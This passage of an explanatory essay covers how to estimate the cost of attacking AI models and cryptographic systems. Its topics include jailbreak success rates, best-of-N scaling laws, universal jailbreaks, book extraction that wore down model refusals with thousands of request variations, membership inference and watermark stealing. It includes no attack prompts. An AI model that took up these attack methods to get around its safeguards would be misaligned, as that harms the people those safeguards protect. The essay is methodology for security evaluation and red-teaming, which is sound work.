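Kaur recommends measuring a test's success rate on a model already known to be unsafe. FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro can serve as that comparison. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 1.8% were universal jailbreaks against Gemini. If Claude Fable 5 were equally vulnerable to this search, the chance of finding no universal jailbreak would be less than 1 in 70 million. Finding none is therefore very strong evidence that Claude is harder to break than Gemini with FAR.AI's toolkit.

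### Combining successes and failures

Most tests produce some successes and some censored results, and the tester must decide how to handle the censored ones. For example, FAR.AI's estimates for Grok are $102, $136, $164 and $206 in four domains and "more than $14,200" in biology. Leaving out biology gives a mean of $152. Treating $14,200 as the actual cost gives a mean of about $2,960, which is neither an estimate nor a bound that the data support. FAR.AI uses the median, $164, which works because biology would be the most expensive domain whether its true cost was $1,000 or $1 million.

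Using a 95% bound in a further calculation can cause errors in either direction. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the false alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disease, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious bound understated her risk. Combining several such bounds can also make the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*.

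Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored data, uses each failed run for what it shows: that the request was still unbroken when the test stopped. In the following invented test of ten requests, six attacks succeeded and four ran out of budget:

| Result | Queries used on each request |
|---|---|
| Succeeded | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 75 |
| Stopped without success | 30, 30, 100, 100 |

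The six successes took 35 queries on average. This average underestimates how many queries it takes to break a request, because it leaves out the four failed runs, whose requests would have needed the most. Counting the failed runs as if they had succeeded when they stopped raises the mean to 47, which is still too low because all four would have needed more queries.

If every query has the same chance of success, the tester can estimate the number of queries per success by dividing total queries by successes. Here that is 470/6, or about 78. With no successes, the division is impossible, but the rule of three gives a lower bound of total queries divided by 3.

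The assumption of a constant chance is often wrong, because some requests are much harder than others. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids it by estimating the share of requests that remain unbroken after each number of queries:

S(t) = product of (1 − successes / requests still under attack), over every success up to t queries

After the successes at 5, 10 and 20 queries, seven of the ten requests are unbroken, so S is 70%. Testing stops for two requests at 30 queries, leaving five under attack. When one of those five breaks at 40 queries, S falls by a fifth, to 56%. At 60 queries, one of the remaining four breaks, and S falls to 42%. The median number of queries needed to break a request is therefore 60, the point at which S first drops below 50%. The two requests whose tests stopped at 30 queries count as unbroken up to that point and don't affect the calculation afterwards.

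The method can't give the full mean cost in this example, because 28% of requests are still unbroken after 100 queries and nobody knows how many more they would need. The tester can report the median and that percentage instead.

Dropping failed runs is especially misleading when comparing models. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of success against one model and a 0.1% chance against another, and the tester stops after 100 queries per request. Without that limit, a success would take an average of 100 queries against the first model and 1,000 against the second. Among the runs that succeed within the limit, the averages are about 42 and 50, so the second model appears to take only about 18% more queries to attack instead of ten times as many.

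Survival analysis also assumes that the decision to stop doesn't depend on how hard the request seems, and testers can easily violate this assumption. If an expert gives up early on requests that look hopeless, the method treats those requests as typical of the ones still under attack and underestimates the cost. Fixing the budget before the test begins prevents this.

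## Averaging over requests and fixing one request

The fixed-target cost is the cost of breaking one target named in advance, and it applies when an attacker needs the answer to a particular request. If any forbidden answer will do, the relevant figure is the worst-case cost for the defender, which is the lowest known cost of breaking any target in scope. Most published figures are averages over a list of requests. These three measures can differ widely because some requests can take thousands of times as many attempts as others.

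### Repeated attempts at one request

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p. Then:

chance of success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The expected number of tries, E, is 1/p. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it fails and he expects to need E more. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If p is 1%, the attacker needs 100 tries on average, but luck matters a great deal. Half of all attackers would succeed within 69 tries, and 5% would need more than 298. To succeed with a chosen probability q, an attacker needs this many tries:

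n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes this formula from Hayes and others, who used it to state how many queries are needed to make a model reproduce a given piece of its training text. When p is small, a 95% chance of success requires about 3/p tries, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

An invented test of 100 requests shows how far apart the averages can be:

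| Number of requests | Chance of success per try | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 89 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The mean of the expected tries is about 1,089. A tester might instead average the chances of success, which gives 1.391%, and divide one by that average, which gives about 72 tries. The results differ because the two methods weight requests differently. The ten hardest requests account for 92% of the 1,089 tries but less than 0.1% of the average chance. The easiest request accounts for 36% of the average chance and has almost no effect on the 1,089. If p is a request's chance of success, the mean of 1/p is always at least as large as one over the mean of p, and the two are equal only if every request has the same p.

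Most tests also limit the number of tries per request. With a limit of 100, 57.5% of the requests will break on average. The successful runs will take about 42 tries on average, and the total number of tries divided by the number of successes will be about 115.

Each of these figures is the right one for a different attacker:

| Tries | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 2 | Accepts any answer and knows which request is easiest |
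| 72 | Accepts any answer and picks a request at random for every try |
| 100 | Needs the answer to the median request |
| 115 | Accepts any answer, and gives each randomly chosen request up to 100 tries before moving on |
| 1,089 | Needs the answer to one request, drawn at random from the list, and never gives up |
| 10,000 | Needs the answer to one of the ten hardest requests |

The figure of 42 doesn't help someone plan an attack, because nobody knows in advance which runs will succeed. An attacker who stays with each request for up to 100 tries spends more than one who switches requests after every try (115 against 72), because each failure makes it more likely that the request is hard.

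Real models show the same gap between averages. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, sent many random variations of 400 harmful requests to small open models and estimated how the chance of success varied between requests. He found that the logarithm of the chance roughly follows a bell curve, which makes the chance itself log-normal. If the bell curve has standard deviation σ, the mean of 1/p is e^(σ²) times as large as one over the mean of p. His fitted values for two Qwen2.5 models imply these costs, with chances capped at 100%:

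| Average | 3 billion parameters (σ = 0.55) | 7 billion parameters (σ = 1.76) |
|---|---|---|
| One over the mean chance | 19 tries | 20 tries |
| Median request | 22 tries | 81 tries |
| Mean of expected tries | 25 tries | 380 tries |

The two models are about equally hard to attack by the first average, but the larger one is 15 times as hard by the last. These figures don't show which model is more robust, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the variations separately for each model. They also underestimate the cost of getting a harmful answer. In an audit of the smaller model, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the successes that his main judge flagged.

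### Power laws from mixed difficulty

If each try has a 1% chance of breaking a particular request, every 69 further tries halve the chance that it is still unbroken. The average failure rate over many requests falls more slowly. Several teams have found that after k tries it falls roughly as a power law, k^(−b). If b is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many tries, and cutting it to a quarter takes 16 times as many.

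Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both patterns can hold at once. Easy requests break early, so the requests that remain are increasingly the hard ones. If f(p) is the density of requests with chance p, then:

average failure after k tries = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only requests with a very small p are still unbroken. For those requests, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose also that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero. Substituting u = kp gives:

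average failure ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

The last integral doesn't depend on k, so the average failure rate falls as k^(−b), even though the failure rate on each request falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a true power law in the average implies this density near zero.

The same density determines whether a mean cost exists. Near zero, the mean of 1/p is:

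∫ (1/p) × C × p^(b−1) dp = C ∫ p^(b−2) dp

This integral is infinite when b is 1 or less. Any single request with a chance of success above zero still has a finite cost. But the average cost over a growing list of requests never converges, because new requests keep being added that are hard enough to dominate the average.

The condition b ≤ 1 seems to be common. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, whose parameter α corresponds to b. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Ten were below 1, although one of those was 0.99. The Beta distribution passed the paper's test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations.

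The fitted curve is useful for predicting how many requests would break with more tries. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the share that would break within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's measured success rate directly gave an error of 12 points, because this method treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible to break.

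They also predicted how many tries it would take to break 95% of the requests. In three cases the predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The prediction starts from the failure rate after n tries:

tries needed = n × (failure rate after n tries / target failure rate)^(1/α)

If 20% of requests are still unbroken after 200 tries, reducing that to 5% takes 3,200 tries when α is 0.5, but about 2 million when α is 0.15. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that risk grows slowly with more tries when α is small, although they write that it grows rapidly.

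The success rate for single tries is a poor guide to what an attacker can do with many tries. In one comparison on GPT-4.1 mini, the attack that was behind on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack. Beyer and colleagues report that the ranking of models can also change when a test allows many answers per request instead of one.

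Biroli disputes that there is a fixed power law. In his tests, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. A log-normal spread would produce this rise because it contains fewer nearly impossible requests than a power law requires. It would also make the mean cost finite. Biroli fitted a log-normal curve and a Beta curve to at most 100 variations per request and extended both to 10,000. The log-normal curve missed the share of unbroken requests by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models, compared with factors of 1.7 and almost 2 for the Beta curve.

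The two curves differ most on requests that almost nobody has broken, and those requests largely determine the mean cost. The mean can therefore be finite or infinite depending on an assumption that the test barely checks. The median and the share of requests still unbroken at a stated budget don't depend on that assumption, which is another reason to publish them.

At very large budgets, the average failure rate can start to fall exponentially. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) prove that this happens if even the safest request has some minimum chance of breaking, and they argue that stronger attacks create such a minimum. Biroli's explanation is that every finite list has a hardest request, which is eventually the only one left. Of the 100 invented requests above, about nine would still be unbroken after 1,000 tries. Nearly all of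 them would be from the hardest ten, so the average failure rate would then fall at the same rate as for those ten.

Testers can tell the two explanations apart by adding requests to the list. When Biroli drew subsets of different sizes from his 400 requests, the exponential fall began later for larger subsets, which supports his explanation for his own data.

### Are the attempts independent?

All of this mathematics assumes that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this assumption on 159 harmful requests and several models, and found that the failure rate for each request falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the assumption predicts. However, the usual estimator of success within k tries ignores the order of the attempts. It gives a nearly exponential curve even if all the successes came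 in one burst, so such a curve is weak evidence for the assumption.

A better check is to compare each request's success rate in the first half of the attempts with its rate in the second half. Biroli similarly compared two experiments on the same requests, one with 100 variations and 300 answers to each, the other with 10,000 variations and one answer to each. The two measurements of difficulty correlated at 0.85 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.96 on the larger. Difficulty therefore seems fairly stable for a given request, at least for one model and one method of attack.

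His two experiments also show why a tester should count variations and answers separately. Suppose half of the variations of a request work 2% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who tries 100 different variations once each has a 63% chance of success. An attacker who picks one variation and draws 100 answers to it has a 43% chance, because that variation may be one that never works.

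In an extreme case, all the attempts may be identical because neither the prompt nor the model's sampling varies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in some of its sets of 100 attempts, and recommends counting the distinct answers.

The assumption also fails when an attacker learns from each refusal and so becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts, or when the provider closes his account and he can't try again. Biroli says his model doesn't cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step. For such attacks, each complete run counts as one trial, like a red-teaming campaign.

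### Any answer, one answer or every answer

When a project needs answers to several requests, the hardest one can account for most of the tries. Suppose a project needs answers to ten requests drawn at random from the 100 in the invented test. There is a 67% chance that at least one of them is among the hardest ten. If exactly one is and the other nine are ordinary, the expected total is 10,900 tries, including 10,000 for the hard request.

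With a limit of 100 tries per request, the attacker would finish the whole project only about 0.4% of the time, even though the success rate for single requests is 57.5%. An attacker who needs every answer is therefore much less dangerous than you would expect from the success rate. One who accepts any answer is more dangerous, because trying each of the 100 requests once gives an 80% chance of at least one success.

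A universal jailbreak changes this calculation because it raises the chance of success on most requests at once. But if a jailbreak just meets FAR.AI's threshold of working on 75% of requests, and each step of a ten-step project independently has that chance of success, the jailbreak would work on all ten steps only about 6% of the time. Otherwise, the attacker would have to rephrase the steps that failed or find a second jailbreak for them.

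The average also depends on which kinds of harm the list covers, given the fivefold spread in computing between harassment and cybercrime.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported recovering 85–90% of the text of some books from language models. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), this figure pools short snippets from many separate outputs, where they are mixed with other text, and doesn't measure recovery of a book as a whole. The experimenters found the right snippets by checking the outputs against the actual book. Someone without the book can't do that, so the experiment doesn't show what it would cost them to read the book this way.

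The critique also estimates the cost of the experiment, which the original paper left out. The experiment generated about 100 times the length of each of 81 books with each of three models, or more than 24,000 books' worth of text in total. This probably cost thousands of dollars, and possibly tens of thousands, which is far more than the price of one of the books.

### The cost of extracting one particular text

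Extraction costs vary enormously between texts because a model produces a passage one token at a time, and the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These are the results for a passage of 50 tokens if every token has the same probability:

| Probability per token | Probability of the passage | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
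| 50% | 9 × 10^−16 | about 10^15 |
| 38% | about 10^−21 | about 10^21 |

For an open model, a tester can read these probabilities and calculate the cost for any chosen passage without sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this for books and Llama 3.1 70B in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested whether the model had memorised a passage by comparing its probability with those of similar passages that could not have been in the training data. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if its probability exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21 depending on the book.

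At a probability of 10^−21 per attempt, a 95% chance of extracting the passage would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. A model can therefore have memorised a text that is infeasible to extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a text extractable only if there is valid evidence of memorisation and the model is almost certain to produce the text within a realistic budget. Under this definition, whether a text is extractable depends partly on its fixed-target cost.

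For closed models, the tester has to make the attempts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. If a model refused to continue a book's opening words, they sent up to 10,000 variations of the request until one worked, and then repeatedly asked for more. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

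| Model | Tries to get past the refusal | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |

Ahmed and colleagues' results differed as much between books as between models. They extracted nearly all the text of four books, two of them in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. An average over all the books would be of little use to a publisher, who needs to know about particular titles.

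The number of tries also leaves out the requests to continue the book, so it isn't the full cost of extraction. It is noisy too, because each number in the table comes from one run. Even if two runs had the same constant chance of success per try, one would take at least 20 times as many tries as the other about one time in ten. The 20-fold gap between Claude and GPT-4.1 on this book is therefore weak evidence of a difference in difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues say they make no general comparison of risk between the models.

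### Measuring the most exposed record

Privacy researchers have a strong argument against averaging over records. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that someone whose data a model leaks doesn't benefit from the model protecting almost everyone else. Each person has one record, so the relevant cost is the cost of attacking that record. Users of a system with one fixed secret key are in a similar position.

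An absurd defence called "name and shame" illustrates the problem. The program reports whether one particular record was in the training data and reveals nothing about any other record. It gives the person in that record no protection, but in a test that averages over 50,000 records, the attacker's rate of correct identifications can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 1 in 50,000. Adding more safe records to the test makes the defence look better, although the exposed person is no safer.

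The same thing happens in a milder form with ordinary models. Aerni and colleagues tested membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. Their models were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. When they allowed false alarms on 0.1% of the images outside the training data, the attack identified 4% of those inside it. They then used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images, to measure the attack's success on each image separately. For the most exposed image, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time at the same false alarm rate.

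Few testers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues propose adding canaries, records that imitate the most exposed ones. For undefended CIFAR-10 models, they used 500 images with deliberately wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. With 64 models, the success rate on the canaries came close to the rate on the most exposed real image. The 500 most exposed real images would have been a worse choice, because exposure falls off quickly and the success rate over all 500 was only 63%.

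Aerni and colleagues retested five defences with canaries and stronger attacks, and found that earlier tests had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Part of that difference comes from the stronger attacks, so it doesn't measure only what averaging hides. The right canaries also depend on the defence. For example, mislabelled canaries are no use for testing a defence that ignores labels. Aerni and colleagues say that finding strong canaries for a given defence is still an open problem.

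The argument only partly applies to jailbreaks. Nobody owns a harmful request the way a person owns a medical record, and the easiest request on a list may be easy because its answer is nearly harmless. Testers should therefore look for the request that costs the least to get answered among those whose answers would do serious harm, and they should choose that group before they see any results.

### Whether the cheapest case is only luck

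One objection to reporting the easiest request is that it may look easiest only by chance. Suppose a tester makes 100 tries at each of 100 requests, and every try has a 1% chance of success. In about 84% of such tests, at least one request will have four or more successes. The tester would then report that this request takes an average of 25 tries or fewer per success, when it really takes 100.

The error is much larger if the tester stops at the first success on each request and reports the shortest run. With the same 100 requests, the shortest run would take 1.6 tries on average. An attacker could not count on needing so few, because that figure leaves out the tries spent on the other 99 requests. The attack on that one request did succeed, but a cost estimate should state the cost an attacker can expect.

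Retesting removes this selection bias. The tester uses the first round only to choose a request, then makes new attempts at it and calculates the cost from those alone. The luck that put the request at the top of the list doesn't affect the new attempts. If the request's true success rate is 1%, the tester would expect about ten successes in 1,000 new attempts. Exactly ten would give an estimate of 100 attempts per success, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55 to 208.

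A truly easy request will pass this test. The one with a 50% chance would break about 50 times in the first 100 tries and about 50 times in the next 100. If the first round picked a request that isn't quite the cheapest, the retest will give a cost somewhat above the true minimum, but that error is more acceptable than a low figure produced by luck. If the tester retests ten candidates and reports the lowest result, however, the selection bias returns, and that request needs another round of testing.

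The success rate depends on the choice of attack as well as the choice of request. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 variants of one attack on Mistral 7B with 100 harmful requests. The best variant succeeded on 81% of the requests, about five times the average over all variants. For every request, at least one of the 36 variants succeeded.

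An attacker who knows the best variant in advance can expect a success rate near 81%, and one who picks a variant at random can expect about a fifth of that. Reaching 100% may require trying all 36 variants on some requests, and the cost should include those tries. Maple and colleagues chose the best variant using the same 100 requests on which they measured its success, so the 81% may be slightly too high. A tester could avoid this bias by choosing the variant on half of the requests and measuring its success on the other half.

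Canaries also avoid the problem, because the tester designs them before seeing which records leak. But retesting a request doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time, so a person should still read the successful answers to the cheapest request.

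## Averaging over secret keys and fixing one deployment

Some systems depend on a key, a secret value that someone picks at random when the system goes into service, and one key may be far easier to break than another. Cryptographers usually handle this by averaging over keys. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) describes the standard definition, in which a system's insecurity at a given running time is the highest probability that any attack has of breaking a randomly drawn key within that time.

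This average suits the designer of a cipher, who can't know which keys people will draw. It is less useful to someone who already has a key and wants to know the cost of breaking it.

### Bit security

A system's strength in bits can take account of an attack's chance of success as well as its cost. Lee (2024), in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, gives the most common definition:

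bit security = the lowest value of log₂(T/ε) over all attacks

T is the cost of an attack and ε is its probability of success. Against an ideal 128-bit key, trying every key has T = 2^128 and ε = 1, while making a single guess has T = 1 and ε = 2^−128. Security in bits is log₂(T/ε), which is 128 for both attacks.

Dividing by ε makes sense if the attacker can repeat a failed attack with a fresh chance of success. He then needs about 1/ε runs, which take T/ε in total.

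Lee points out that this reasoning fails when the attacker only has to tell two things apart, such as the output of a random number generator and truly random bits. Guessing at random is right half the time, so ε is now the amount by which the attacker's success rate exceeds 50%. For any generator with a 128-bit seed, there is a quick test with an ε of about 2^−64. Under the definition, even an ideal generator therefore has little more than 64 bits of security.

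An attacker with such a small edge hasn't achieved much. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one, so some cryptographers use T/ε² for problems of this kind. In 2018 Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed a single definition for both kinds of problem. As Lee presents it, they replace ε with this advantage:

advantage = I(X; Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the amount of information in the secret X. Y is a variable constructed from the attacker's answer, and I(X; Y) is the amount of information Y carries about the secret. The attacker may decline to answer.

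Suppose two attackers each try to guess a secret bit. The first always answers and is right 51% of the time. The second answers only 2% of the time but is then always right. If he guessed at random the rest of the time, he would also be right 51% of the time overall, so ε is 0.01 for both. The second attacker is more dangerous because he knows when he has succeeded. Micciancio and Walter's advantage is about 70 times as large for him, at 0.02 compared with about 0.0003 for the first attacker.

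Lee objects that Y has no intuitive meaning when the answer is wrong, and that two essentially identical problems can get different numbers of bits. Lee's own definition measures how much work an attacker must do before an observer could tell the attacker from someone guessing blindly. For problems of telling two things apart, Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024) prove in *Bit Security* that the 2018 definition is equivalent to one that Watanabe and Yasunaga proposed as a rival in 2021, so the choice between those two matters less for such problems.

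### One weak key in a thousand

A weak key is one that an attacker can break much more cheaply than most. As an illustration, suppose that one key in 1,000 breaks for $1 and each of the others costs $1 million. The attacker can't tell which kind he faces until he has spent the dollar. The mean cost is:

0.001 × $1 + 0.999 × $1,000,000 ≈ $999,000

The mean is about 1,000 times too high for an attacker who will accept any deployment. He can spend $1 on one deployment after another until he finds a weak key, which takes 1,000 tries on average and so has an expected cost of $1,000. The mean is close to the expected cost for an attacker who must break a specific deployment, because he has a one in 1,000 chance of paying $1 and otherwise pays $1 million.

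The usual definition of bit security leads to the opposite error. The $1 attack has an ε of 0.001, so its T/ε is $1,000, while T/ε for the expensive attack is $1 million. The definition takes the lower figure, which is right for an attacker who can move on to another deployment. For the owner of an ordinary key, that figure is 1,000 times too low, because repeating the $1 attack on that key will never work.

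Elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way to agree on secrets over an open network, largely avoids this problem. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, explains that an attacker can turn one user's key into many random-looking keys, and that breaking any of them reveals the original. An attack that worked on one key in 1,000 would therefore work on any chosen key after about 1,000 tries. This makes the average over keys almost as informative about one key as about all of them.

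Bernstein also criticises NIST, the US standards agency, for defining a cipher's strength by the average time an attack takes. An attack that runs for less than the average time could still have a 60% chance of success or more. If 60% of keys took an hour to break and 40% took a year, the average would be nearly five months, but an attacker with one day could break 60% of the keys.

### Attacking many keys at once

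An attacker with many targets can save work even if no key is weak. Suppose U people encrypt the same known message, each with a different key. The attacker encrypts that message with a guessed key and checks whether the result matches any of the U encrypted messages. Each guess is checked against all U keys at once, so he can expect to find one of them after about 1/U of the work needed to find a particular person's key.

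Having many targets helps only an attacker who doesn't care whose key he breaks. If he attacks 2^40 AES-128 keys at once, or about a trillion, the first break would take about 2^88 guesses instead of 2^128. With 2^100 guesses, as Bernstein notes, he would break thousands of keys, but the chance that he had broken a particular person's key would still be only 2^−28, or about 1 in 270 million.

Cryptographers disagree about whether such attacks matter in practice. Yehuda Lindell called them "way out of range for everyone", and Bernstein (2022) replied that 2^98 guesses were feasible on a large scale and would break about 2^10 of the 2^40 keys. In 2015, Bernstein estimated that serious attackers could perform somewhat more than 2^80 useful operations a year. At that rate, 2^98 guesses would take up to about 260,000 years, so Lindell's view seems more accurate unless attackers have far more computing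 power than Bernstein assumed in 2015.

Two systems with the same strength for one key can differ widely when there are many. Bernstein compares ciphers with 80-bit keys and elliptic-curve systems with 160-bit keys, both of which take about 2^80 operations to break once. His figures for a batch of 2^20 keys, or about a million, imply these costs:

| Attacker's goal | 80-bit cipher | 160-bit elliptic curve |
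|---|---|---|
| Break one named key | 2^80 | 2^80 |
| Break the first of 2^20 keys | 2^60 | 2^80 |
| Break all 2^20 keys, cost per key | 2^60 | 2^70 |

A buyer told that both systems have "80 bits of security" won't learn that breaking the first of a million keys takes a million times less work for the cipher. The elliptic-curve system's first key is as hard to break as a single key on its own, but breaking all million takes about a thousand times less work per key, on average. *Everybody's a Target* (2019) states that, for public-key encryption in general, breaking m of n keys takes at most m times as much work as breaking one, and is not guaranteed to take that much.

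The first success can also let an attacker repeat it with almost no extra work. A draft standard from 2000 for UMAC, a method of authenticating messages, said that an attacker who tried 2^60 forgeries would probably succeed once. Bernstein says the correct number of successes is at least 2^58, because a few lucky forgeries reveal enough of the secret key to forge any message.

### Preparing once for many targets

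If preparation costs F, serves n targets, and leaves a marginal cost of m for each one, then:

cost per target = F/n + m

The Logjam attack is a well-measured example. Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret over an open network, using a large public prime number that many servers share. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes this attack on servers that still accepted 512-bit primes, an obsolete size. Most of the work depended only on the prime, so the researchers could do it before choosing a target.

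The preparation took about a week for each prime and used about 89,000 core-hours, where one core-hour is an hour of work by one processor core. After that, breaking an individual key exchange took a median of 70 seconds on a 36-core server, or at most about 0.7 core-hours. The cost per exchange therefore depends almost entirely on how many the attacker wants to break:

| Exchanges broken | Core-hours per exchange |
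|---|---|
| 1 | 89,001 |
| 1,000 | 89.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 |

About 45,000 of the most popular secure websites accepted the obsolete primes. Of these sites, 82% used the same prime and 10% used a second. The rest used 463 different primes, with an average of seven or eight sites per prime. The preparation for the most popular prime took about 2.4 core-hours per site that shared it, compared with about 12,000 for a typical rare prime. An attacker who had prepared nothing and wanted to attack one particular site would have needed about the same amount of computation in both cases.

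Adrian and colleagues also estimated the cost of attacking the widely used 1,024-bit primes. Special hardware that could prepare for one such prime per year would cost roughly $13 million, although the underlying computing estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. Preparing for one common prime would have exposed about 3.6 million SSH servers, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. The hardware would cost less than $4 per server, and each key exchange would take an estimated 30 core-days to break. A company that compared the full $13 million with the value of its own server would have concluded that the server wasn't worth attacking, because it ignored the other servers the same hardware would expose.

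Bernstein thinks defenders should focus on making attacks infeasible, not on removing the discount by giving every server its own prime. He recommends that everyone share one elliptic curve large enough to make even the first break infeasible. The discount would then be no use to attackers, because they couldn't complete that first break. AI developers don't yet have this option, since attackers have broken leading models for a few hundred dollars or with a few hours of expert work.

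Leaving F out of the calculation makes the estimated cost far too low. The best ordinary attack on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, takes about 2^128 operations. Bernstein and Lange show that after about 2^170 operations of preparation, an attacker could break a key with about 2^86 more. The standard definition of security counts only the second figure, so P-256 appears to have lost 42 bits of security. Bernstein and Lange stress that the attack is unrealistic and that users "have nothing to worry about". Even if the attacker spread the preparation over 2^42 (more than four trillion) keys, each key would still take about 2^128 operations.

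The attack also needs a stored table of about 2^86 entries. When Bernstein and Lange multiply an attack's running time by the size of the hardware it occupies, the preparation no longer saves anything. They recommend measuring cost this way and changing the definition to count the work of finding an attack.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. If some prompt breaks a model, then sending that prompt is an attack that takes one query. If we left out the cost of finding that prompt, almost every model would appear to cost less than a cent to break.

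### Watermark keys

A developer that watermarks its model's output may use one secret key for millions of texts. *MarkSec* (2026) distinguishes three goals for an attacker who doesn't know the key: stealing reusable information about the watermark, removing the mark from a text, and forging it on another. The attacker may see only the marked text, or also the original prompt, or even the model's token probabilities. *MarkSec* uses these differences to determine which attacks are directly comparable. A cost estimate that assumes access to the probabilities doesn't apply to a service that returns only text.

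*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack whose cost fits the formula F/n + m. The attacker pays for queries to the developer's model and uses the answers to approximate the secret rules. He can then use that approximation to forge watermarks and to help remove them, without paying for the queries again.

Suppose learning the rules costs $200 and each forgery then costs 1 cent in computing. If the attacker forges 10,000 texts, the average total cost is 3 cents per text. If the developer changes the key after 100 forgeries, the average is $2.01. But changing the key helps less if the developer's detector has to keep accepting the old one, because forgeries made with the old key will still pass.

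A published cost of forging or removing a watermark may come from one key or be an average over several, and the tester should say which. If a tester breaks five randomly drawn keys for less than $200 each, the reasoning behind the rule of three lets them say with 95% confidence that at least 55% of all keys can be broken for less than that. The remaining keys, up to 45% of the total, could be much harder to break. Listing the five costs is more informative than giving only their mean, especially if one key was far cheaper to break than the others.

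The developer can also run the attack on the key it actually uses. If that key is weak, the developer can generate another with almost no effort, but it can rarely replace a model so easily.

### Secrets that stay fixed and secrets that change

Some defences make random choices of their own, for example by altering each request slightly before the model sees it. The cost of breaking them depends on when they make those choices. Suppose an attack costs $1 per try and succeeds against one in 1,000 of a defence's possible random choices:

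| | New choice for every query | One choice, fixed at installation |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of one try | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost of breaking any deployment | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost of breaking a named deployment | $1,000 | $1 for one in 1,000; this attack never breaks the rest |

A tester who tried each of many deployments only once could not tell these two defences apart. The tester would also have to try the same deployment many times. The successes would all come from a few deployments if the choice were fixed, but would be spread over all of them if there were a new choice each time.

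Which design is better depends on who is choosing. The fixed choice protects most customers completely from this attack but leaves a few exposed to anyone who spends a dollar, while the changing choice gives every customer the same modest protection. A bank that runs one deployment might accept the small risk of being exposed, but a supplier with 100,000 customers could expect about 100 of them to be exposed.

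If a supplier gives every customer's assistant the same secret instructions, an attacker who defeats them once can use the result against every customer. If each customer has different instructions, the attacker may have to start again each time. Instructions that all followed one template would save him much of that work, so a tester who has broken one deployment should measure how much work it takes to break a second.

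### A deployed model is a single draw

Training a model also involves chance, because the initial parameters and the order of the training data are random. A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines both. Two models trained the same way but with different seeds may cost different amounts to break.

An average over many such copies describes the training method. The 20,000 image models that Aerni and colleagues trained are a small-scale example. The attack's near-perfect success on the most exposed image shows how badly the training method exposes that image, but doesn't guarantee that any particular model exposes it.

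The developer of a commercial model trains one set of parameters, adds one set of safeguards, and serves both to every user. If one training run in 1,000 produced a model that cost $1 to break, and the rest produced models that cost $1 million to break, the average over runs would be about $999,000. But the deployed model would cost either $1 or $1 million to break, and if it cost $1, all its users would be exposed at the same time.

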